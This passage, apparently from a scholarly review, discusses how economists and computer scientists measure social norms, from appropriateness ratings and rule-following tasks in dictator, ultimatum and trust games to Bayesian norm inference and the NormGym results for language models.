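| Standard and bully games | 0.656 | 1.858 | $5.66 | 57% |
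| Lazear and colleagues, opting out | 0.811 | 2.304 | $5.68 | 57% |
| List, taking $1 | 1.456 | 1.941 | $2.67 | 53% |
| All three together | 0.750 | 1.856 | $4.95 | |

Krupka and Weber conclude that people are willing to pay a fairly constant amount, around $5, to behave appropriately. The first two experiments support this well. Both weights are about 24% higher in the second than in the first, as they would be if people had the same preferences but followed them more closely. This difference cancels out in the ratio 2γ/β, which is almost identical in the two experiments.

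List's experiment does not fit, because his dictators were willing to pay $3 less than those in the first experiment, a difference almost three times its standard error. Krupka and Weber point out that when they let the weights differ between experiments, none of the four differences was significant on its own. But their figures also allow a joint test. Giving each experiment its own weights raises the total log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the observed choices) from −672.3 to −644.1. That is an improvement of 28, when about 5 would be significant at the 5% level. The test overstates the evidence because it treats the ratings as exact, and part of the improvement may come from differences in how closely people followed their preferences. Still, the improvement is hard to reconcile with a single pair of weights.

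The stakes may explain the difference, as Krupka and Weber acknowledge. List's dictators had $5 to divide and those in the other two experiments had $10, and in all three experiments people were willing to pay a little over half of the sum. Raters may use "very inappropriate" for the worst action in the game they read about, so the same words may describe a smaller wrong when less money is involved.

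Predictions for larger sums depend heavily on whether people would give up a constant dollar amount or a constant share of the money to act appropriately. Under the weights from the first experiment, if the ratings stay the same, the money a dictator gives up by splitting $100 equally lowers the log-odds of that choice by about 33, and its greater appropriateness raises them by about 3, so almost nobody would do it. If willingness to pay instead rises in proportion to the stakes, people would split $100 equally as often as $10.

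A more demanding test is to estimate the weights in one experiment and use them to predict behavior in another. With the weights from the standard and bully games, Krupka and Weber predicted the main changes in the experiments by Lazear and colleagues and by List. For List's smaller stakes, they predicted more fair behavior than occurred.

They also predicted the results of the game in which dictators could avoid learning how their choice would affect the recipient. The 2013 article credits this game to Dana, Cain and Dawes, but the description matches the experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang that Bicchieri discusses. The 2008 paper reports that 44% of dictators stayed ignorant, while Bicchieri reports 56%. Using the 44% figure lowers the minimum share of people whose choices cannot be explained by payoffs alone from 30% to about 18%.

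In the 2008 ratings, knowingly taking $6 and leaving the recipient $1 scored −0.66, while staying ignorant and taking $6 scored 0.19. Combining these ratings with the 2013 weights gives a numerical prediction.

| | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose $5 each when the payoffs were known | 74% | 91% |
| Chose $5 each when the payoffs were hidden | 37% | 68% |
| Stayed ignorant | 44% | 41% |

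The second row covers cases where the hidden payoffs were the same as the known ones. The model predicts how many people avoid the information and that fair behavior declines as a result, but it again predicts too much fairness. Since being fair cost only $1 here, this error is also consistent with people caring less about norms, in dollar terms, when the stakes are small.

### Measuring each person's norm weight

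All of these estimates assume that everyone has the same weights. An average of $5.66 could mean that everyone would pay about that much, or that some people would pay nothing and others far more. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) looked for a way to measure individual differences without using a social situation.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measure how much a person cares about rules and norms in general by how long she waits at red traffic lights in a simple task. She moves a stick figure across a screen past five lights, each of which turns red as the figure approaches and green five seconds later. She loses money for every second she waits, but the experimenter has told her that the rule is to wait. Waiting helps nobody, so a person who cares only about payoffs, including other people's, should walk straight through.

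They then compared waiting times with conduct in several games:

- In dictator games, people who had waited longer gave more.
- In ultimatum games, they demanded higher offers before accepting but did not make higher offers themselves, which the model allows because proposers also consider what responders will accept.
- In trust games, groups made up of people who had waited longer returned a larger share of the money they received, but did not send more.
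- In repeated public goods games, groups of this kind kept up their contributions, while contributions fell quickly in groups of people who had waited less.

The researchers had sorted people into groups for the last two games without telling them how. When they ran the public goods game without sorting people, waiting times were unrelated to contributions. They explain this by a norm of contributing as long as others do, so a rule-follower in a mixed group stops when the others stop. This is plausible, but it means that the measure predicts an individual's contribution only if one knows who else is in the group.

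Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also collected appropriateness ratings with Krupka and Weber's method and estimated norm weights from choices in the games. People who followed the rule more strictly in the traffic-light task tended to put more weight on the norm. This supports the utility function, because the task provides information about γ that does not come from choices in the games.

In *A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018) replaced the traffic lights with two buckets because traffic habits differ between countries. Participants place each ball in either bucket. A ball earns 10 cents in the yellow bucket and 5 cents in the blue one, and the experimenter says that the rule is to use the blue one. With 100 balls, for example, always following the rule costs $5. Among 1,090 participants in five countries, many always followed the rule,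 many always broke it, and the rest did some of each.

| Country | Other task | Participants | Correlation with rule-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Dictator game | 44 | 0.42 |
| United States | Dictator game | 70 | 0.51 |
| Canada | Dictator game | 66 | 0.06, not significant |
| Italy | Choices between two divisions of money | 118 | 0.41 |
| Turkey | Voluntary tax payments in later rounds | 128 | 0.22 |

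Across the three countries with a dictator game, the correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.19 for the traffic lights. A correlation of 0.31 means rule-following accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how people rank by generosity.

The task also ranks people by norm weight better than it measures the weight itself. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov write a participant's utility as x + φg(x), where x is the number of balls she puts in the yellow bucket, g(x) is how appropriate that is, and φ is her norm weight. To simplify, they let a ball earn $1 in the yellow bucket and nothing in the blue one. She stops breaking the rule when one more dollar is no longer worth the loss of appropriateness, which happens when φ = −1/g′(x). If g(x) = 1 − 2(x/100)², someone who breaks the rule with 25 balls has twice the norm weight of someone who breaks it with 50. If the exponent is 3 instead of 2, the first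 person has four times the weight of the second. The task does not reveal which g is right. Many people always follow the rule, which gives only a lower limit on φ, or always break it, which gives only an upper limit.

### Obedience or respect for norms?

Someone who puts every ball in the blue bucket may be obeying the experimenter. When participants asked about the rule, the experimenters answered that "this is the rule of the experiment". Obeying a person in charge may be a different trait from caring about what one's peers consider right. For example, a soldier might follow every order and still keep all the money in a dictator game.

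Obedience could also produce the correlation with giving. A participant who wants to please the experimenter might follow the rule and then share money because she guesses the experimenter hopes to see generosity. In the 2018 experiments, the dictator game came after the rule-following task and also involved moving balls between two buckets, which may have encouraged people to treat the second task like the first. The ultimatum results are harder to explain this way, because nobody told responders to reject low offers, and rejecting them costs money.

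An experimenter could separate the two traits by having another participant, who has no authority, state the rule, or by using a game in which the norm allows selfishness. According to Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's model, if people think that a dictator who has earned the money may keep it, rule-followers and rule-breakers should both keep everything. If rule-followers still gave more, they would probably be responding to something other than the norm.

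The 2018 paper also shows a problem with estimates that combine one group's ratings with another group's choices. Rule-breakers and rule-followers agreed that an equal split was the most appropriate division, but rule-breakers rated selfish divisions as less inappropriate than rule-followers did. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest that rule-breakers may be excusing their own selfishness.

Suppose two people both have a norm weight of 2, but one rates splitting 1.6 points more appropriate than keeping everything, while the other rates it 1.2 points more appropriate. The norm adds 3.2 to the first person's log odds of splitting and 2.4 to the second's. A researcher who assigns both the average gap of 1.4 will estimate their weights at 2.3 and 1.7. She will conclude that one cares more about the norm, when they care equally but disagree about how strict it is. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov recommend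 measuring ratings, rule-following and choices in the same people, although someone who has just rated a selfish choice as very inappropriate may then be less willing to make it.

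## The case for combining choices with measured beliefs

A proposer's offer in the ultimatum game reflects both her preferences and her guess about which offers the responder will accept. Some economists therefore keep choices as their main evidence but also ask people what they expect.

Manski (2004) makes the general argument in *Measuring Expectations* that when people don't know what their actions will lead to, many combinations of preferences and expectations fit the same choices. Researchers usually get around this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski thinks it "hopelessly optimistic" to assume this in general, because people would have to learn the probabilities from limited experience, and economists who try to learn them from data often fail.

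Economists who make a wrong assumption about people's expectations can miss a preference that people do have. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they guess how much a college degree would raise their pay. An economist who assumes that they take it into account will calculate returns to college that differ from the ones they expect. She may then find that their choices don't follow the returns she calculated, and wrongly conclude that they don't care about pay. Manski recommends asking people for their expectations as probabilities and using the answers in the model of their choices.

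### Fairness or fear

Suppose a proposer with $10 offers $5, which she is sure the responder will accept. If she had offered $3, she would have kept $7 with probability p and nothing otherwise. A selfish proposer prefers to offer $5 when 7p is less than 5, or when p is below about 71%. She may therefore have offered $5 out of fairness or only because she feared rejection.

If she says that $3 had a 95% chance of acceptance, fear of rejection is no longer a good explanation. Offering $3 would have earned her $6.65 on average, so she gave up $1.65 to split the money equally. She might have done so because she dislikes risk, but only if she dislikes it strongly. If she valued money by its square root, for example, she would prefer to offer $3 whenever the chance of acceptance was above 85%.

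The stated probability also shows how strong her concern for equality must be. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, keeping $7 while the responder gets $3 is worth 7 − 4β to her. She prefers the equal split if p(7 − 4β) < 5, which means that

β > (7 − 5/p)/4.

The proposer's β must be above 0.43 if p = 0.95, but only above −0.75 if p = 0.5, and even someone who moderately enjoys being ahead has a β above −0.75. A researcher who assumes that the proposer's belief is 95% when it is 50% could therefore attribute a substantial dislike of inequality to a selfish person.

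Manski shows that the problem remains when proposers can offer any amount. He considers selfish proposers, who maximize their own expected payoff, and fair-minded ones, who maximize the expected product of the two players' payoffs. Each kind may hold one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $10 to divide, the proposers make the following offers:

| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
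|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six proposers offer $5, including two of the three selfish ones.

*Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* proposes a method for games like this one that requires neither measuring beliefs nor assuming them. The method puts bounds on how common each type of person is, but in general does not identify the exact shares. The paper argues against assuming rational expectations because, under that assumption, participants already know how other people decide, which is what the experimenter is trying to find out.

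Stated probabilities can narrow such bounds. If 60 of 100 proposers offer $5 and the researcher does not know their beliefs, all 60 could be selfish. If 40 of them say that a $3 offer had a better than 71% chance of being accepted, at least those 40 seem to care about something besides their expected earnings.

### What Dutch proposers believed

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, applied Manski's advice to a representative sample of the Dutch population. In an online ultimatum game, 377 proposers chose how to divide €10, and 335 responders said which possible offers they would accept. Proposers could offer €4.50 or €5.50 but not €5, so they had to offer either more or less than half. Another 260 people played a dictator game with the same options.

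After the proposers had chosen, the researchers asked a random half of them how many out of 100 people would accept each offer, and the other half how many would reject it. The researchers used Fehr and Schmidt's utility function but let the dislike of inequality grow faster or slower than the inequality. They multiplied the utility of each division by the proposer's own estimate of the probability that it would be accepted, and applied the logit choice rule.

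The proposers' beliefs were far from accurate. The table compares actual acceptance rates with the typical belief the model implies for its baseline group, young women with little education and low income. Beliefs did not differ significantly between social groups. The last two columns show what a selfish proposer would expect to earn.

| Offer | Responders who accepted | Typical belief | Expected earnings at the actual rate | Expected earnings at the typical belief |
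|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 11% | €0.53 | €1.07 |
| €1.50 | 16% | 31% | €1.32 | €2.64 |
| €3.00 | 32% | 42% | €2.22 | €2.93 |
| €4.50 | 93% | 54% | €5.13 | €2.99 |
| €5.50 | 92% | 59% | €4.12 | €2.65 |

To see whether the stated beliefs mattered, Bellemare and colleagues re-estimated the model assuming that every proposer knew the actual acceptance rates. They then used both versions to predict choices in the dictator game, where recipients cannot reject offers. In the experiment, 7% of dictators gave nothing and 51% gave €4.50. The version with stated beliefs predicted 7% and 44%, while the version with actual acceptance rates predicted 67% and almost none.

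The expected earnings in the table may explain why the two versions differ so much. At the actual rates, a selfish proposer more than doubles her expected earnings by offering €4.50 instead of €3, so fear of rejection is enough to explain the higher offer. At the typical belief, she gains only 6 cents, so proposers who strongly favored €4.50 probably had another reason, which should make them generous as dictators too. A selfish person would do better with an offer other than €5.50 under either set of probabilities, yet 53% of proposers chose it.

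The estimates also show that similar offers can have different causes in different groups. β was about three times as large for people over 54 as for otherwise similar people under 35, and it was smaller for people with more education than for those with little. In the model, proposers in all these groups make mostly near-equal offers, but young, educated proposers do so mainly for strategic reasons and older, less educated ones mainly because they dislike being ahead. A study of students alone would therefore underestimate how much the Dutch dislike inequality.

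Many responders also disliked being ahead. About 45% said they would reject an offer of the whole €10. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, this requires a β above 1, which they had ruled out. But saying this cost responders little, since only about 1% of proposers made such an offer.

### Beliefs about trust

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) show that using only dictator games would avoid the whole problem but could not separate social preferences from the moral concern that Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe use to explain rejections. Someone with this concern, which van Leeuwen and Alger call Kantian morality, puts a weight κ on what she would earn if both players used her strategy and 1 − κ on what she expects to earn.

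One of their trust games shows how beliefs can separate the two motives. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second. The second player can then keep 90 points and leave the first with 10, or give some back so that both get R. Each person has an even chance of being the first or the second player. Suppose a woman would always give points back but is sure that the man she is playing with would not. If she cares only about the payoffs she expects, R should not affect whether she trusts him, because she expects 10 for herself and 90 for him whatever R is.

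If she has a κ of 0.25, R does matter. Trusting him costs her 20 points when she moves first, or 10 points on average over the two roles, which counts as a loss of 7.5 with a weight of 0.75. If both players followed her strategy, trusting would raise her earnings from 30 to R. With R = 50, the gain is 20 and counts as 5, so she does not trust him. With R = 70, the gain is 40 and counts as 10, so she trusts him.

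A selfish person might switch in the same way if she thought 40% of people give points back. Trusting would earn her 26 points on average with R = 50 and 34 with R = 70, compared with 30 for ending the game. The researcher can tell the two women apart by asking what they expect.

Van Leeuwen and Alger had 136 people at Tilburg University play 18 games: six trust games, six ultimatum games and six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. Each person decided what to do in both roles and then estimated how others would decide. The researchers dropped 24 people whose estimated parameters were implausibly large. They estimated an α of 0.16, a β of 0.24 and a κ of 0.10 for the other 112 taken together.

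Dividing these people into two types fitted the data much better:

- About 62% disliked both being ahead and being behind.
- About 38% disliked being behind but did not mind being ahead.

Both types had a κ of 0.10. When van Leeuwen and Alger replaced the stated beliefs with the actual frequencies of each choice, the model fitted less well, and the second type appeared to enjoy being ahead and to have a stronger moral concern. The average beliefs were fairly accurate. For example, 33% of people gave points back in the trust games, and the average estimate was 28%. The differences therefore probably come from individuals whose beliefs were further from the actual frequencies.

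The parameters also depend on an assumption about risk, even when beliefs are measured. Van Leeuwen and Alger first assumed that people don't mind risk. When they assumed instead that people value points by their logarithm, which makes people averse to risk, the model fitted better, β fell from 0.24 to about zero, and κ doubled to 0.20. A proposer who dislikes risk has a reason to offer an equal split, and researchers who ignore risk may mistake that reason for a dislike of being ahead.

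### Preferences before and after social information

People may also look to others to decide what they want to do. Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024), in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, separated this influence from people's own preferences by measuring the preferences first. They had 174 students choose between paintings and between possible answers to knowledge questions. In each task, the students made 50 choices without knowing what anyone else had chosen, then 10 more after seeing the choices of five other participants.

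Students never made the same choice twice, because they might have repeated themselves just to be consistent. To predict how strongly a student would prefer painting A to painting B, the researchers used her earlier comparisons of each with two other paintings. They then estimated the utility of option j as

U = λvⱼ + f·ln(sⱼ) + random error,

where vⱼ is how much she likes the option, sⱼ is the share of people she expects to choose it, and f measures how much she follows others. If she comes to expect that the ratio of people choosing A to people choosing B is twice as high as she had thought, her odds of choosing A are multiplied by 2 to the power of f. On average, f was 1.22 for paintings and 2.61 for questions, so her odds rise about 2.3 times for a painting and 6.1 times for an answer.

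Dvorak and Fischbacher inferred the expected shares from the students' choices instead of asking for them. The best-fitting model implied that students initially expected others to share their preferences. Without this bias in the model, the estimate of λ for the questions rose from 2.89 to 6.28. The simpler model attributed part of the effect of students' beliefs to their preferences.

None of these choices affected anyone else's payoff, but a researcher could use the same design to study giving. She would measure how much people give at several prices, then show them what randomly chosen others gave and ask what they now expect most people to do. People arrive with expectations of their own, so their first choices would still reflect some social influence, but their later choices would show how much new information changes their behavior.

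### Predicting other people's generosity

Beliefs can also concern other people's preferences. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had participants alternate between choosing in dictator games and predicting what another participant would choose. They drew all payoffs at random from 1 to 5. They estimated one set of parameters from the choices and another from the predictions, using the same utility function for both, so they could compare what people care about with what others think they care about.

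Their Utility Bayesian Model describes how a predictor learns. Suppose a chooser can take 5 and leave 1 for the other person, or take 4 and leave 4. The predictor thinks the chooser is equally likely to put a weight of 0 or 0.5 on the other person's payoff. With the logit rule and no other motives, a chooser with a weight of 0 picks the 4/4 division 27% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. The predictor therefore expects 4/4 with a probability of 45%. If she then sees the chooser pick 4/4, she uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the higher weight from 50% to 70%, and her predicted probability of 4/4 in the same game rises to 52%.

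The actual model lets the weights take many values and includes other motives. A researcher infers a participant's initial beliefs and learning speed from the participant's predictions. Stanley and colleagues found that the model predicted participants' guesses better than non-Bayesian alternatives and over 15,000 models in which people sort others into a few types.

Most choosers cared about the other person's payoff, but they gave their own about nine times as much weight. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, which is the opposite of what Fehr and Schmidt assume. Predictors correctly expected people to care mostly about themselves, but wrongly expected them to dislike being behind more than being ahead. A proposer with this mistaken view might expect responders to reject more low offers than they do, and so offer more to avoid rejection. A researcher who assumed she knew responders'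 true preferences could then mistake her caution for generosity.

Predictions are also an imperfect measure of beliefs. A predictor's guesses may look erratic because she thinks the chooser is erratic or because she answers carelessly. Stanley and colleagues use a single parameter for both causes because each pair of participants played too few games to estimate the two separately.

### Beliefs stated to justify a choice

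People may adjust the beliefs they report to justify what they have done. A proposer who offered $5 because she feared rejection might try to seem generous by saying that an offer of $3 had a 95% chance of acceptance. A researcher who believed her would conclude that her β was above 0.43. Another proposer who offered $5 because she cares about equality might claim that she feared rejection to avoid looking naive, which would hide her real preference.

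Bellemare and colleagues are open to this objection because they asked about beliefs after the choices and did not pay for accuracy. Their model allows people with different preferences to hold different beliefs, and they found that proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance had a weaker dislike of being behind. But the model treats reporting errors as random, which they would not be if people adjusted their answers to fit their offers. The prediction for the dictator game is somewhat reassuring, because the dictators were different people and seriously distorted beliefs would probably have produced preferences that predicted their gifts badly.

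Van Leeuwen and Alger paid people for accurate beliefs with a quadratic scoring rule, which deducts an amount proportional to the square of the error. In a simple version with a $10 prize, someone who believes an outcome is 95% likely but reports 50% loses about $2 on average. Reporting 85% costs her only 10 cents on average, so the payment discourages large lies much more than small ones.

Paying people for both choices and beliefs can distort the beliefs they report. Someone who trusts another player with money could insure herself by predicting that he will keep it, because she would earn something from the prediction if he did. Van Leeuwen and Alger prevented this by paying for choices in one randomly selected game and for beliefs in another.

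Paying people for accurate answers does not help if they sincerely believe their own excuses. A researcher could instead tell some proposers, chosen at random, how often earlier responders accepted each offer, much as Bursztyn and colleagues corrected the beliefs of randomly chosen Saudi husbands. If these proposers now believe that a $3 offer has a 95% chance of being accepted and many still offer $5, the evidence of fairness no longer depends only on their earlier answers. Dvorak and Fischbacher's design has a similar advantage, because the students did not choose whose decisions they saw.

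The wording of the question can distort even honest answers. In the Dutch experiment, proposers who estimated how many people would accept an offer gave lower chances of acceptance than those who estimated how many would reject it. For an offer of €3, the typical answers estimated with the model are about 31% and 53%. Bellemare and colleagues assume that the true belief lies halfway between them. Asking the question both ways let them measure the gap, but they cannot tell from the stated beliefs alone whether the halfway point is right.

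### Whether asking changes the choice

Asking people what others will do may make them think harder about others' behavior and then choose differently. The evidence from public goods games, which van Leeuwen and Alger review, is mixed. Croson (2000) found that asking about beliefs reduced contributions, Gächter and Renner (2010) found that it increased them, and Wilcox and Feltovich (2000) found no effect.

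Bellemare and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about beliefs only after people had decided, although this let proposers justify their offers. Van Leeuwen and Alger also asked after the choices in each game, but their participants played 18 games, so the questions about one game could affect choices in the next.

A researcher can test whether asking about beliefs changes choices by asking a random half of the participants before they choose and not asking the rest. If both halves choose alike on average, the questions probably had little effect on behavior, and she can use the beliefs that people stated before they had a choice to justify. If the halves differ, she can estimate normal behavior from the choices of those she did not ask, but she will have to infer their beliefs from the others' answers.

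## The case for inferring norms from conduct and punishment

Some computer scientists think an observer can learn a group's norms the way a newcomer does. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new employee at a care home, who has to find out when she may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. She watches what people do and notices who gets a frown or a correction. If researchers could learn norms this way, they could avoid surveys, along with the risk that people distort their answers or that the questions change their behavior.

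An observer who sees only choices cannot separate how much people care about a norm from what it requires, and so needs a second kind of evidence. When others scold a woman for keeping all her money, we see both her choice and their objection to it.

### How one scolding can decide between two rules

Suppose an observer arrives in a fishing village and considers three possibilities. Under a broad rule, anyone with a large catch must share it. Under a narrow rule, only boat owners must. Or there may be no rule. At first she thinks all three are equally likely.

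She then needs the likelihood of each observation she might make, which is its probability under each possibility. Say 90% of people share when a rule requires it and 50% share when none does. Neighbors scold 60% of those who break a rule and, for other reasons, 5% of those who keep their fish without breaking one. After each observation, she multiplies the probability of each possibility by the likelihood of what she saw and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This is Bayes' rule, and computer scientists call its use on a set of candidate rules Bayesian rule induction.

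| | At first | Five boat owners share large catches | A man without a boat keeps a large catch | Neighbors scold him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rule | 33% | 49% | 16% | 70% |
| Narrow rule | 33% | 49% | 80% | 29% |
| No rule | 33% | 3% | 4% | 2% |

The boat owners' sharing makes it likely that there is a rule, but it doesn't help distinguish between the two rules, however many owners share, because both predict sharing equally well. The man's decision to keep his fish favors the narrow rule, which he hasn't broken, but his neighbors' scolding reverses this in favor of the broad rule. If they had said nothing, the probability of the broad rule would have fallen to 7%.

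How often people share is evidence about empirical expectations, since villagers see the sharing too and probably expect it to continue. Scolding is evidence about normative expectations, because it shows villagers what others think they ought to do. A social norm looks the same as a habit or a custom as long as everyone shares, but scolding can help distinguish it from both. Scolding is less useful for distinguishing a social norm from a moral conviction, because either can lead people to scold someone who keeps his fish.

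### Rewards and rules

An observer could instead treat the scolding as a negative reward and use IRL to infer a reward function. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argued that a reward learned this way does not represent a norm. In one example, an agent in a shop can buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The trinket is worth $60 to the agent, and the penalty for getting caught is 100. Buying is therefore worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of getting caught, so the agent steals whenever p is below 30%. A second agent that learned its rewards by watching the first would learn to steal too. In this reward function, the penalty only lowers the expected value of stealing. An observer who used rule induction could infer from the same penalty that there is a rule against stealing, even if most people broke it.

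Norms can also depend on the order of events. Another example by Arnold and colleagues amounts to a building with three rooms, where anyone who enters the hall from the office must go to the library next, and anyone who enters it from the library must not return to the library next. If the state records only which room a person is in, no reward function can represent both rules, because the right move from the hall depends on which room the person came from.

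Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested this argument with a simulated care robot. A patient occasionally gives or withdraws consent, and the robot should provide care only if the latest signal was consent. An IRL algorithm learned from 30 demonstrations by a robot that obeyed this norm. In each of 500 trials, the robot trained by IRL did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps.

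Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing memory, because the state did not record the patient's latest signal. But the state did record whether the robot had provided care on the previous step, so a robot could have followed the norm by obeying each new signal and otherwise repeating its last action. The failure was probably caused by the form of the reward, which depended on which of six states the robot was in and not on what it did there. The robot's actions also had no effect on the patient's next signal, so under any such reward, the best policy is either always to provide care or never to provide it. The three rooms are a better example of the problem with memory.

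Advocates of IRL can reply that designers should add the missing history to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that designers who don't yet know the norm can't know which events matter. If they include the entire history, the agent never encounters the same state twice and can't generalize from one case to another.

Their own method, norm inference, searches for a rule in a logical language with terms such as "always" and "until". It favors short rules that the observed behavior breaks much less than random behavior would, and it keeps track of the history each rule needs. The search is slow, and they expected it to take a long time to find the consent rule.

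Kasenberg and colleagues also tried the method on agents that followed no norm and moved around a 16-square grid to collect randomly assigned rewards. In many cases, an apprentice that obeyed the inferred norm earned almost as much as the agent it had watched. They see this as a strength, because assuming that an agent follows a rule can help predict its behavior even when it follows none. But because the method finds norms whether or not an agent follows one, it is of little use to a researcher who wants to know whether people share because of a norm.

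### Rules that people only seem to follow

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, made a similar inference with a fixed list of 68 possible rules. Their simulated agents eat apples and can clean a river, whose pollution slows the growth of new apples. Some rules forbid an action, such as taking apples from another agent's territory, and others require one, such as cleaning the river when it is more than 30% polluted. A newcomer assumes that the other agents all know the same rules and mostly obey them while pursuing their own interests.

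The newcomer can learn a rule by seeing others pass up something they would normally want. Suppose taking an apple adds 1 to an agent's utility and breaking a rule subtracts 3. Under the logit model of choice, an agent walks past an apple on someone else's land 27% of the time if there is no rule against taking it, and 88% of the time if there is. A newcomer who starts out 5% sure of the rule will be 95% sure after seeing agents walk past such apples five times.

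An agent that cared about the owner of the land might also leave the apple alone. The newcomer can infer a rule only because it assumes it knows what the others want. Economists who infer altruism from choices make the opposite assumption, that no rule affects those choices.

In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three agents follow five rules for 300 steps. By the end, it was at least 95% sure of 83% of these rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it was this sure of were real. It had therefore learned about four real rules and nine false ones. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan identify two main causes:

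- The newcomer mistook accidents for rules. It concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, but the others cleaned the river so regularly that it rarely got that dirty.
- It judged each rule separately. After learning a rule, it therefore also accepted similar ones that the same behavior seemed to support.

The newcomer also tended to conclude that no rule required farmers to pay cleaners in apples. The rule did exist, but farmers often had trouble catching up with the cleaners to pay them.

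Other observers make the same kinds of mistake. According to *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), a real prohibition can make some places impossible to reach, and an observer may then infer that those places are forbidden too. Children also infer norms too hastily. In a study cited by *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), three-year-olds inferred a social norm from a single action.

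Researchers can also find a regularity that helps people coordinate and call it a norm. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a car at a crossing. They compared successful encounters with failed ones and identified three principles, including that the player with the advantage should go first. An AI agent that used these principles scored 43% higher with human partners than people scored with each other. But the pedestrian lost 150 points in a collision and the driver only 100, so a selfish pedestrian had good reason to let the car go first. The researchers did not ask players what they thought people should do, and players had no way to punish each other.

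Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also left sanctions out of their experiments, but they suggest adding them because sanctions are both evidence of a norm and a reason to comply with it. If cleaners had scolded farmers who failed to pay them, the newcomer might have realized there was a payment rule.

### Learning arbitrary norms from public sanctions

Li and colleagues built NormGym to test whether AI agents can learn norms from both conduct and sanctions. A newcomer joins five to nine others in a simulated café and has to reach a seat or the counter and then leave. One of 50 hidden norms applies. The norms are arbitrary so that a language model can't rely on what it already knows about good manners. One requires everyone to leave by the left door, another allows people to move only on even-numbered turns, and a third assigns seats by shirt color. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everybody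 can see.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and at each step can revise a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. Li and colleagues then test it in the same café and in another setting, such as a bank or a library, without letting it revise the statement. They arrange each test so that the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

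| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller language models succeeded in at most 4% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when given the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. Li and colleagues had 50 people each try two of 25 norms, and counted only the best of the roughly four attempts at each norm. The human figure therefore shows that people can learn most of these norms, but it overstates how well a typical person does.

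The models' stated beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe it must not move near people from other groups. It watched others make 173 such moves without a penalty, but gave up the belief only when it was penalized for something else. Every violation in NormGym leads to a sanction, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to reject the belief. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on others' experiences and their own.

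Models also added rules. In Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% of the rules had no basis in the true norm and another 29% only repeated the instructions. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the norms, its success rate on similar norms rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from what happened to others.

People learned most of the norms from conduct and sanctions, so these failures don't show that such evidence contains too little information. But the evidence in NormGym is unusually good, because sanctions are immediate, public and certain, and the norm never changes. The other people in the café are scripted and have no views about what one ought to do, and a norm is defined as whatever leads to a sanction. So NormGym can't test whether sanctions among real people reveal their normative expectations.

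### When punishment is missing or misleading

If nobody breaks a norm, an observer never sees anyone punished for it. In the fishing village, she could watch boat owners share for years without learning whether the rule also applies to people without boats. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian approach to norm identification*, note that learning from sanctions works well when sanctions are common but is harder when people mostly comply. Li and colleagues avoided this difficulty by ensuring that every learning phase included someone who ignores the norm.

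Even when someone breaks a widely obeyed norm, others may not react. In *On social norms and beliefs*, Garcia and Wei (2021) present a model in which people have imperfect information about what others have done, and the expected sanction is lowest when obedience is most common. One possible reason is that people give each other the benefit of the doubt. Suppose 90% of villagers who keep their catch appear to have kept it, but so do 10% of those who share. If half of all villagers share, someone who looks guilty is guilty 90% of the time. If 95% share, she is guilty only 32% of the time, so her neighbors have good reason to say nothing.

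A researcher could break a norm herself, for example by cutting in line, and see how people react. But she could hardly do this with a serious norm, and she would learn about only one action at a time. Raters can judge all eleven ways to divide $10 in a few minutes, including divisions that nobody chooses.

An observer makes a different mistake when people never voice their approval. An observer of the Saudi husbands would probably have underestimated how many men approved of women working outside the home, as most of the husbands did. Her conclusion would have matched the husbands' normative expectations but not their personal normative beliefs. She could have predicted that few women would work, but not that correcting the husbands' beliefs would change anything.

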